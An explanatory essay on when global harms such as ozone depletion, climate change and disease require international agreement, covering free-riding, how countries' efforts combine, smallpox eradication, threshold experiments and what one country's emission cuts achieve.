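# When a Global Harm Can Be Prevented Only by International Agreement

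## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A global harm is damage that reaches every country, wherever the activity that causes it takes place. Examples are climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer, the band of gas high in the atmosphere that filters ultraviolet light. Both are transboundary harms, meaning that activity in one country causes damage in another. A government that learns of a global harm has to decide whether to act alone, gather willing partners or wait for a treaty that binds every country. Acting alone may cost a lot and change little, but the damage may build up for decades if the government waits for everyone to agree.

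The United States did all of these within ten years to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. The US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for other countries. It later pressed for strict international controls alongside Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway. The talks led in 1987 to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-destroying chemicals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tells this history in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) and compares it with that of the much less successful Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997.

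### Public goods and free-riding

An intact ozone layer is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else (non-rivalry) and nobody can shut others out from using it (non-exclusion). The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from a neighbour's, and if a town dims its street lamps, everybody there sees better. An open sea fishery is different because a fish that one boat lands is gone for the next, and a licence system could in principle keep boats out.

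A global public good is a benefit that reaches all countries, whether or not they helped provide it, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. Countries are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it.

Barrett illustrates the problem with the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share and both pollute. Some invented numbers make the logic plain. Suppose a clean-up costs the country that carries it out $8 billion, and that each clean-up is worth $5 billion to each country, because the water mixes. The net results, in billions of dollars, are these:

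| | Canada cleans up | Canada does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **US cleans up** | US +2, Canada +2 | US −3, Canada +5 |
| **US does nothing** | US +5, Canada −3 | US 0, Canada 0 |

If Canada cleans up its pollution, the United States gains $2 billion by cleaning up too and $5 billion by doing nothing. If Canada does nothing, the United States loses $3 billion by cleaning up and loses nothing by doing nothing. Either way, the United States is $3 billion better off leaving its pollution alone, and the same is true for Canada. So both countries do nothing and gain nothing, when each could have gained $2 billion if both had cleaned up. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has miscalculated, but each has counted only its own gains. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) likewise writes that global public goods often give each country's leaders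 reason to act in ways that leave all countries worse off.

The same point holds generally. Let *c* be the cost of an action to the country that takes it, *b* the benefit to that country, and *B* the benefit to all countries together. The country gains by acting alone when *b* > *c*, and the world gains when *B* > *c*. The problem arises when *b* < *c* < *B* (in the example, 5 < 8 < 10), because the world would gain from the action but the country would lose by taking it alone. Barrett uses nearly the same inequality for goods that countries either supply or don't, such as a new vaccine. The United States stood to gain more from a polio vaccine than the vaccine cost, so it had reason to pay for one without partners. Vaccines against tropical diseases that don't affect rich countries have no such obvious funder. If *B* is smaller than *c*, supplying the good makes the world poorer, even if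 the benefit is global.

So a harm can be global without creating a prisoner's dilemma. If each clean-up were worth $9 billion to the country that carried it out, both countries would clean up even without a treaty.

Where the dilemma does exist, two countries can escape it by each promising to clean up for as long as the other does. If one breaks the promise, the other withdraws, so each is choosing between a gain of $2 billion and no gain. The threat to withdraw is believable because a country left cleaning up alone loses $3 billion and would do better to stop. With many countries, the threat is weaker. Those still cooperating would have to give up a large shared benefit to punish one defector, and they may prefer to carry on. Barrett's evidence is that other countries were willing to go ahead with Kyoto after the United States declined to take part.

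### Why treaties rest on consent

Within a country, the government can counter free-riding by compelling people to contribute. National defence is a public good, and governments pay for it with taxes and, in some countries, recruit soldiers by conscription. People who evade either can be imprisoned. Governments also order companies to cut pollution, usually without compensating them.

No authority holds such powers over states. The United Nations cannot tax. Its members owe it dues, but membership is voluntary. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Even the arrangements closest to legislation let states opt out. The assembly of the World Health Organization can adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that explicitly reject them. Such rules also tend to be modest. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the regulations then in force required governments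 to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and Barrett notes that they had no legal obligation to disclose it. Within weeks the disease had spread around the world.

The economist Todd Sandler (2004), in *Global Collective Action*, adds that governments are reluctant to give up autonomy even when they sign agreements. They include escape clauses, such as the option to ignore a World Court judgment against them, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council keep a veto. He also expects inaction when no leading nation backs action on a problem, when a solution needs many countries, or when waiting might show that the expense was unnecessary.

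But Sandler's examples include plenty of successes. Governments accept common rules for shipping, air traffic and the allocation of radio frequencies. Most already had similar rules at home, so they gave up little freedom, and they gained from the growth in trade and communication. Treaties that depend on consent can therefore work, but only if they leave each member better off inside than outside, if necessary through payments for joining or penalties for staying out. Barrett doesn't think a world government would obviously do better, since peoples want different things and any central authority would favour some over others.

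### How CFCs destroy ozone and how carbon dioxide builds up

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule. Most of it lies between about 15 and 35 kilometres up, where, according to UNEP's *20 Questions and Answers*, it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. CFCs reach that height because they are stable and, as Open Oregon's *Ozone Depletion and Short-Lived Climate Pollutants* explains, do not dissolve in rain. After several years they drift up into the ozone layer, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom that destroys an ozone molecule comes out of the reactions unchanged, so it can destroy more. Infoplease's *Ozone Depletion* says that one atom destroys over 100,000 ozone molecules.

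The calculations depend on where the gases go and how long they last. Winds spread them throughout the lower atmosphere, according to NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, so a tonne does much the same damage whichever country releases it. Some CFCs last for a century or more. Global emissions of ozone-destroying gases peaked in 1987, but WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels only by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The size of the ozone hole also varies from year to year with the weather. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds around the pole, but scientists still expect recovery later this century, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA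 rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026).

Carbon dioxide warms the planet by absorbing part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off. Burning coal, oil and gas adds more of it to the air every year. Oceans and plants take up some of this addition, but much of the rest stays for centuries, so warming depends far more on the running total of emissions than on any single year's. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and a country responsible for a tenth of that stops completely, the other countries still emit 36 billion tonnes the next year, and the total keeps rising, nine-tenths as fast as before. Ending all American and Chinese emissions would not remove the gas already in the air, but it would cut future additions by roughly two-fifths, since by Sunstein's figures the United States produced about a fifth of the world's emissions and China was heading for nearly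 a quarter. His conclusion that, because emissions accumulate, ending them in both countries would not make a major dent in the problem is therefore too strong.

### Worthwhile, sufficient and owed

Arguments about whether a country should act alone often confuse three questions. Is the action worthwhile for the country, meaning that its own people gain more than they lose? Is it sufficient to prevent the harm? Is it owed, meaning that the country has a duty to act whether or not it is worthwhile? The answers can differ, most clearly in the case of ozone.

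In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the Montreal cuts alone would cost the United States $21 billion and bring Americans $1,373 billion in benefits from fewer skin cancers and cataracts, both in 1985 dollars. Sunstein allows that the agency may have had an interest in a favourable answer, but even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the cost. For the United States, then, *b* was far greater than *c*, and Sunstein argues from this that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma. Yet the projected loss of ozone by 2100 was 50% with no controls anywhere and 49% with the United States acting alone. The cuts could benefit Americans so much and still make almost no difference by 2100 because they would have slowed the loss for decades before emissions from other countries outweighed them.

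One country is sometimes enough to prevent a global harm. In an example that Anomaly takes from Barrett, a country with the right missiles might divert an asteroid and save everybody. For climate change, many countries have to cut their emissions, though Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the result.

Whether an action is owed depends on different facts, such as who caused the harm and who can afford to repair it. In the ozone negotiations, India and China stressed that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. Sunstein discusses such claims as matters of corrective justice, the principle that those who cause an injury should repair it. In his account, the US government followed its perceived material interest on both ozone and climate. It joined the ozone treaty, whose benefits to the country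 exceeded the costs, and rejected the climate treaty, whose benefits to the country did not, according to prominent analyses of the time. He nevertheless thinks corrective justice gives the United States very good reasons to help the countries most vulnerable to climate change. If he is right, a country can owe an action even when the costs to itself exceed the benefits.

An action that does not prevent a harm may still reduce it, delay it or make it easier for others to join in. The most common mistake is to conclude that a government need not act because its action won't solve the problem. This reasoning has some force when an action would achieve nothing at all, because it is then hard to say what a duty to act would be for. A government therefore has to check which of these effects its action would have before it excuses itself.

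### Proportionality and the order of the tests

Even if only a treaty binding every state would avert the harm, states might still be wrong to adopt a particular one. The legal standard of proportionality requires that a measure can achieve its aim, that no less burdensome measure would, and that the harm averted justifies its burden. In the 1978 spray-can ban, for example, American regulators limited the burden by prohibiting CFC propellants only in nonessential products and setting criteria for exempting essential ones. A worldwide treaty could fail this standard by leaving out a major producer, by binding a hundred countries when ten would have been enough, or by imposing a burden greater than the damage it prevents.

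A government first needs to find out how countries' efforts combine. The ozone layer depends on the total of everyone's emissions, while the eradication of a disease depends on the last country to stamp it out. The government can then calculate what it would achieve alone. If that falls short, it should ask whether a coalition, a group of some but not all states, could prevent the harm. If no coalition could, there is a case for binding every state, and the next tasks are to find terms that reluctant governments will accept and to test whether those terms are proportionate. The government also needs to work out what its country owes before an agreement is reached, which can take a long time. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Rowland and Molina's paper. The same order of steps applies to advanced AI, but there people disagree from the first step about whether restraint by one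 country, or even by most countries, would reduce the danger at all.

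## Find out how countries' efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the smallest amount that anyone provides, while under the best-shot rule everyone gets the largest. Barrett and Sandler later applied these rules to dealings between states. Other goods, called threshold goods, appear only once the total effort reaches a certain level.

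Suppose a large country contributes 6 units of effort, a middle-sized country 3 and a small country 1. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be these contributions, and let *X* be the amount of the good that all three receive.

| Type of good | Rule | Result of 6, 3 and 1 | If the middle country stops | If the small country stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Weakest-link | *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
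| Best-shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Threshold of 8 | Supplied if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 8 | Supplied | Not supplied | Supplied |

Whether the threshold good survives a departure therefore depends on which country leaves. If the middle country leaves, the good is lost, because the other two provide only 7 of the 8 units needed. If the small country leaves, the other two still provide 9.

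The rule also determines where extra help is useful. Suppose a donor can pay for one more unit of effort in any country. For a summation good, the donor can choose the cheapest place, since the total rises to 11 wherever the unit is added. For a weakest-link good, only help to the small country raises the amount, from 1 to 2. For a best-shot good, the donor should help the large country. For the threshold good, the extra unit has no benefit because the total is already high enough.

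Cuts in ozone-destroying gases and carbon dioxide follow the summation rule. Knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good. The March of Dimes, a private American organisation, funded the research behind the Salk and Sabin vaccines, which the whole world now uses. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods lists defence against a deliberately released pathogen as a weakest-link good. A country cannot rely on every other country to stop such an attack, so Barrett expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

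Many real problems fall between these types. A short correction to the 1983 paper, Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives a formula for cases between summation and weakest-link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and multiplies each by a weight:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and all the others 0, it gives the minimum. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the example comes to 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. A unit of effort from the small country then adds the most to the total, but effort from the other two also adds to it.

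### How strongly each rule tempts countries to free-ride

With a summation good, a country usually has some reason to act alone, because the first cuts in pollution cost very little. But it stops cutting too early. Suppose each unit of cuts is worth 2.5 to each of three countries, and a country's first unit costs it 1, its second 2, its third 3 and so on. A country that counts only its own benefit stops after two units, so the three countries cut 6 units in total. But each unit is worth 7.5 to the three countries combined, so it would be best for each to cut seven units, for a total of 21.

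A weakest-link good leaves less room for free-riding, because a country that does less than the others reduces its own benefit along with theirs. No country gains by doing more than the least active one. If three countries are willing to do at most 6, 3 and 1 units, all of them will do 1, since anything more would be wasted. That may be too little. In Hirshleifer's analysis of two contributors, the best outcome is above the level at which the less willing one stops, so the more willing country would have a reason to pay the other to do more.

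The temptation to free-ride is greatest with a best-shot good. Once the large country supplies 6 units, the 3 and 1 from the other countries add nothing, so those countries may as well do nothing. This does no harm if the large country goes ahead, but if each country waits for another, the good may never be supplied. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions on people who contributed in turn, and strongly confirmed that free-riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

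### Goods that are all or nothing

Some goods, such as the eradication of a disease or a particle collider, must be supplied in full or not at all. For such goods, Barrett looks first at the country that gains most. If its benefit, *b*₁, is greater than the cost, *c*, the good will probably be supplied, because that country would gain even if it paid the full cost. If *c* lies between *b*₁ and the joint benefit, *B*, countries have to share the cost.

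Suppose now that the good would be worth $6 billion to the large country, $3 billion to the middle one and $1 billion to the small one. If it costs $5 billion, the large country gains $1 billion by buying it alone. If it costs $8 billion, the large country would lose $2 billion by buying it alone. But it could pay $5.5 billion and the middle country $2.5 billion, and each would gain half a billion while the small country paid nothing. The large and small countries could not cover the cost without a loss if the middle one didn't contribute, because the good is worth only $7 billion to the two of them. If it costs $12 billion, the countries should not buy it, because it is worth only $10 billion to all three combined.

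Barrett thinks countries will usually coordinate in such cases. Governments jointly fund the European particle physics laboratory CERN, set up under a 1953 treaty, and the fusion reactor project ITER, neither of which would probably have repaid a country that funded it alone. A government that withdraws from such a project risks losing the whole project, whereas one that lets its carbon emissions rise slightly loses only a small part of the benefit of a stable climate. Still, the condition shows only that a deal is possible. The large country might hold out for a smaller share of the bill, and the project could fail while governments bargain.

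### Smallpox: a good that needed every country

An infectious disease dies out in a country once each case leads, on average, to less than one new case. Epidemiologists write *R*₀ for the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, the number falls to (1 − *p*)*R*₀, which is below 1 when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*₀. For polio, *R*₀ is about 6, so roughly 83% of people need to be immune. For measles, *R*₀ can be more than twice as high, in which case more than 90% need to be immune.

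Eradication requires every country to reach this level of vaccination, so it depends on the country with the lowest rate. Botswana, for example, got rid of smallpox, but the disease returned from South Africa. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* quotes Sandler and a co-author as saying that success "hinges on the country that does the least". Eradication is therefore both a weakest-link good and an all-or-nothing good.

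Barrett argues that smallpox eradication needed little enforcement, even though every country might seem to have had a veto over it. All the rich countries had eliminated the disease at home before the worldwide campaign began, but they had to keep vaccinating in case it returned from abroad. Once the last country eliminated it, that country and all the others could stop vaccinating for good, so it had a strong reason to finish. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part provided the others do theirs.

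Other diseases may lack this feature. Suppose elimination would cost the last country $10 million and save it only $7 million, but would save the rest of the world $100 million. The country would refuse unless others paid at least $3 million of its costs. In Barrett's model, the last country also has less reason to vaccinate its own people as its neighbours vaccinate more of theirs, because fewer infections cross the border. Eradication can then be a prisoner's dilemma, and it may need strong international institutions.

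Smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. Barrett's chapter puts the benefits of eradicating it at $1.35 billion a year, at least $1 billion of it in developing countries. Discounting future benefits at 3% a year, and assuming they continue forever, gives a present value of $45 billion. The campaign received about $98 million in outside aid, so Barrett calculates a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1.

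But the ratio of 459 to 1 is the return on foreign aid alone, which was a minority of the cost. The poor countries where smallpox still circulated paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it, which implies a total of about $300 million. *The cost of disease eradication. Smallpox and bovine tuberculosis* (1999) gives the same total. At that cost, the ratio falls to 150 to 1. This still counts the savings from the start of the campaign, which took about ten years. If the savings begin ten years later, the ratio is about 110 to 1. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett puts it at about 90 to 1. The 459 to 1 ratio also omits what governments have since spent on vaccine stockpiles in case someone releases the virus deliberately. Even after all these corrections, eradication remains an extraordinary bargain.

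A worldwide ratio also doesn't show what each country had to gain. The United States alone saved $150 million a year. It could have paid for all the outside aid and recovered the money within eight months of the savings starting. So *b*₁ was far greater than the aid required, and by the all-or-nothing condition the money should have been easy to find.

The smallpox eradication campaign nearly failed for lack of money. The World Health Organization's members approved its first budget by only two votes. Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, recalled that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during its first seven years. About a third of the outside aid came from compulsory contributions that the organisation's assembly had voted for, and governments gave the rest grudgingly. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) acknowledges that theory does not predict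 this, since neither eliminating the disease nor aiding that work should have been vulnerable to free-riding.

Barrett's explanation is that governments did not understand how much they stood to gain. The recent failure to eradicate malaria had also made them sceptical. Luck played a part. The task force suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, a war the World Health Organization had no power to stop. A country can be the weakest link because it is poor or at war, and penalties will not help such a country vaccinate its people.

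### What happens when nobody knows the threshold

A threshold that everyone knows should discourage free-riding, because a country that holds back may bring disaster on itself. Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested this with a game, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats. Each of six players received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. The group needed to collect €120. If it succeeded, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it failed, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

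If every player paid an equal share of the target, €20, each was certain to keep the other €20. In a group that failed, a player who had paid nothing could expect to keep €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and €36 at the 10% risk. Contributing therefore made clear financial sense only at the 90% risk, and even then only about half the groups reached the target.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost a further sum, €15 in the basic version. Before buying, the students negotiated by proposing a total for the group and pledging an amount of their own, though neither was binding.

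In 20 of the groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of these groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after the students had bought their chips. All 20 groups suffered the loss. They had proposed higher totals than the groups with a known threshold, about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80. When the threshold was known and only the size of the loss was uncertain, at anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold.

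The cause is how much one chip changes the risk of loss. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, since the chip would have returned €0.05, but then loses €15 because the group falls short. Suppose instead that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 and the group is about to buy 200 chips, enough to be safe. Holding back one chip still saves €0.95, but it raises the risk of the €15 loss by only one in a hundred, which costs the player €0.15 on average. So the player gains by holding back, and the other players have the same incentive.

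The chip costs its buyer €1 and is worth €0.20 to that player (€0.05 in return and €0.15 in reduced risk), but it is worth €2 to all ten players together. Each player therefore does better by not buying it, though the group does worse. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with *b* < *c* < *B*.

The calculation also shows how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation fails. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, one chip reduces the risk by 1 ÷ the width of the range. Holding back becomes profitable when the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* with 500 students, again in groups of ten, using five ranges centred on 150.

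| Possible threshold | Average cost to a player of holding back one chip | Saving from holding it back | Groups out of ten certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | €0.95 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | €0.95 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | €0.95 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | €0.95 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | €0.95 | 0 |

In the 145 to 155 range, the six groups that were not certain to escape had at least a 30% chance of doing so. When the range was ten chips wider, every group failed. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those of the 2012 paper so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, and they should not count as a second confirmation. The three narrower ranges are the new evidence, and their results fit the theory's prediction of where cooperation would succeed and where it would fail.

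*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a separate experiment with similar results. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty generally reduced success. Success fell most when players did not know the odds either, which is closer to the position of governments facing climate change. Groups did better when their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication also helps in related games, although it did not sway committed free-riders.

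Students with identical stakes are a poor stand-in for governments, and Barrett and Dannenberg do not say how wide a range real countries could tolerate. Students facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated to some extent. They bought about half as many chips as the others, and many of them stopped at the ten cheap ones. Uncertainty removed the reason to make the last, expensive contributions. Better science could restore that reason, but only if it narrows the range far enough. The range is very wide in one estimate that the 2014 paper cites, which puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts of carbon dioxide per million parts of air. Warnings precise enough to change behaviour may also come too late for emission cuts to help.

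### Ways to misclassify a problem

Cutting emissions helps even if some countries don't join, because each country's cuts add to the total. People who call it pointless unless every country joins are making the common error of treating a summation good as a weakest-link good. In the example, losing the small country reduces the total from 10 to 9. It would fall to zero only under the weakest-link rule. The opposite error is to assume that one country's extra effort can make up for another's neglect when it can't. Rich countries could have vaccinated their own people against smallpox twice without eliminating it from the Horn of Africa, where it lasted longest.

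People can easily mistake diplomatic targets for thresholds, the points at which damage jumps. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord, a climate agreement, set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, but countries' pledges were too small to meet it. Setting a target does not create a threshold there, and scientists hold many views about where dangerous changes begin. A government that expects fear of a threshold to make its partners do their share needs evidence that the threshold exists and that its position is known precisely enough for that fear to work.

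Some problems require several goods, and countries' efforts combine differently for each. Smallpox eradication first needed a vaccine, which one country could have invented for all. It then needed money, which any donor could add to, and finally elimination in every country. Planners who treated the whole campaign as a weakest-link problem would have overlooked that outsiders could pay to help the weakest countries eliminate the disease.

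Barrett's classification of drug resistance as a weakest-link good also seems too simple. A resistant strain can arise in one careless country and spread everywhere, but Barrett also notes that resistance grows as people use the drugs more, so restraint elsewhere should still slow it. Hirshleifer's weighted formula describes this better than a pure minimum does.

Knowing how efforts combine is not enough to predict whether countries will cooperate. Eradicating polio, like eradicating smallpox, depends on the country that does the least, but Barrett warns that countries may never be able to stop vaccinating against polio. If so, the last country to eliminate the disease would not save the cost of vaccination, which would have been its reward for finishing.

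Governments can also change the incentives when the harm still depends on the total. Oil tankers once carried ballast water in their oil tanks and flushed it into the sea, and the harm depended on the total from all ships. From the 1920s governments negotiated limits on how much ships could discharge, but they had no effective way to enforce them. In the 1970s they required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check. Ports could turn away ships without them, so the more countries enforced the rule, the more a shipowner gained by complying. By late 2003 the treaty covered almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage.

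## Calculate what one country can achieve alone

In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's use of CFCs, so it could do more about them alone than any other country. Sunstein writes that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after news reports about the ozone layer. The government's 1978 ban then reduced American production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95%. Neither change cost much, because people could easily do without spray cans.

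The ban did not cover other uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and air conditioning. European governments refused to follow it, arguing that the science was speculative and the costs high. Europe then overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. To judge whether a country in this position should act anyway, we need to estimate how much its own people would gain and how much of the harm would remain.

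### What American action on ozone would have achieved

The table below gives the Environmental Protection Agency's late-1980s estimates of what the Montreal cuts would bring the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars. It also gives projections of how much of the ozone layer would disappear. Sunstein takes both sets of figures from a book by Barrett.

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
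|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits to the United States | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar the United States spent. Under the treaty, the country would have made the same cuts at the same cost of $21 billion, but other countries' cuts would have brought Americans another $2,202 billion in benefits. So the United States had good reason to start without a treaty and also to press for one.

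In the rows on ozone loss, American action alone would have prevented about a third of the projected loss by 2050 but only a fiftieth by 2100, because other countries' emissions, especially those of developing countries, were growing and the American share was shrinking. The treaty would have prevented about 98% of the loss by 2100. American action was still well worth taking, but an estimate of what one country can achieve needs a date, because the same cut can look substantial after sixty years and negligible after 110.

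The agency projected that a lack of controls would lead to more than five million deaths from skin cancer and 25 million cases of cataract by 2165. Many of these were far in the future, so the value of preventing them depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of later benefits. A $1 million benefit 100 years from now is worth about $52,000 today at a rate of 3%, and about $370,000 at 1%. Sunstein notes that the American analysis used a relatively low rate, which favours action, though a return of 65 to 1 leaves a wide margin for error.

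Other countries had to check whether *b* > *c* with their own figures, not the American ones. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, so Sunstein suggests that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had relatively little to gain. Developing countries did not think that cuts would pay for themselves.

### Voluntary cuts before the treaty took effect

If many countries stood to gain by cutting CFCs on their own, some should have done so without a treaty requiring it. According to Sunstein, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that many countries reduced their emissions before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and by more than it required.

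But in a footnote, Sunstein doubts that countries would have made all or most of these cuts without "the shadow of obligations" under the coming treaty. The negotiations spread information about the danger and about substitutes. The prospect of limits gave companies a reason to develop new chemicals, and an early cut was a useful signal to voters and other governments. A country that cut its emissions in 1988 may have been following its own interest or preparing for a rule that it expected to bind everyone.

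The dates help to separate these explanations in one case. The American ban came nine years before the Montreal Protocol, when attempts at an international agreement had failed, so the treaty cannot have caused it. Either explanation could account for cuts made after serious talks began. European governments asked for a freeze in 1987 when the United States wanted deep cuts, which suggests that they would not have halved their emissions alone. Even members of the US delegation said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. The voluntary cuts are good evidence that some countries will act without a treaty, but they do little to show that the treaty was unnecessary.

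### How much warming one country can prevent

For carbon dioxide the sum is simpler. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), from the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, describes a nearly straight-line relationship between the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have emitted and the rise in global temperature. Eighty20's *Carbon Overload* gives the panel's figures. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. So:

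warming avoided = tonnes avoided × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes. China produces 32% of the fossil emissions and the United States 13%, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. New Zealand emitted only 31.9 million tonnes in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *New Zealand's Greenhouse Gas Emissions in CO₂ Equivalent*.

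Suppose that one of these countries stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow, that it would otherwise have continued at its present rate for 25 years, and that no other country changed its plans. The last column of the table uses the remaining carbon budget for 2°C, which is the amount the world can still emit with a 50% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. CSIRO estimates this budget at 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years of global emissions at the current rate.

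| Country that stops | Tonnes avoided over 25 years | Warming avoided | Likely range | Delay in using up the 2°C budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.8 billion | 0.0004°C | 0.0002–0.0005°C | 6 days |
| United States | 124 billion | 0.06°C | 0.03–0.08°C | 3 years |
| China | 306 billion | 0.14°C | 0.08–0.19°C | 9 years |

If every country carried on as now, the next 25 years of emissions would add about half a degree of warming. By ending all its emissions, which no government proposes to do, China could prevent more than a quarter of that warming, and New Zealand less than a thousandth. India's emissions are on course to rise by 4.4% in 2026, an increase of about 130 million tonnes, or four times New Zealand's annual emissions.

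Despite India's increase, the world is slightly cooler than it would have been without New Zealand's cut. Whether a country may disregard so small an effect is a moral question that arithmetic cannot settle.

The formula covers only carbon dioxide, but methane makes up an equally large part of New Zealand's greenhouse gases. It also ignores leakage, the part of a cut that is undone by emissions growth elsewhere, which would make the true effect of a carbon dioxide cut smaller than the table suggests. Nor does it include the possibility that one country's example or inventions lead others to cut, which would make the effect larger.

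### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs, and whom

Preventing a few hundredths of a degree of warming can be worth a great deal of money if each degree does enough damage. Economists measure this damage with the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to everyone in the world, now and in the future. The domestic cost of carbon counts only the harm to one country. The social cost is the sum of every country's domestic cost.

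These are the *B* and *b* of the earlier inequality for a single tonne, and *c* is the cost of avoiding that tonne. A government that cares only about its own people should make every cut that costs less per tonne than the domestic figure, while one that counted the whole world's losses would keep cutting until the next tonne cost as much as the social figure.

The economists Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, set this out formally. Let *D* be the share of its economy that a country decarbonises, *Y*(*T*) the size of the economy when the world has warmed by *T*, and *C*(*D*) the cost of the cuts as a share of the economy. The country's well-being is then:

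*W* = *Y*(*T*) − *C*(*D*) × *Y*(0)

Its emissions are (1 − *D*) × *Y*(0), in suitable units, and *T* depends on the emissions of all countries together, *E*, through a function *S*(*E*). When the country avoids one more tonne, it pays the marginal cost *C*′(*D*). In return the world warms less by *S*′(*E*), which is the warming per tonne used in the last table, and each degree avoided saves the country −*Y*′(*T*). It should therefore keep cutting until:

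*C*′(*D*) = −*Y*′(*T*) × *S*′(*E*)

The right-hand side is the domestic cost of carbon. A planner for the whole world would replace −*Y*′(*T*) with its sum over all countries, and so would always cut emissions more.

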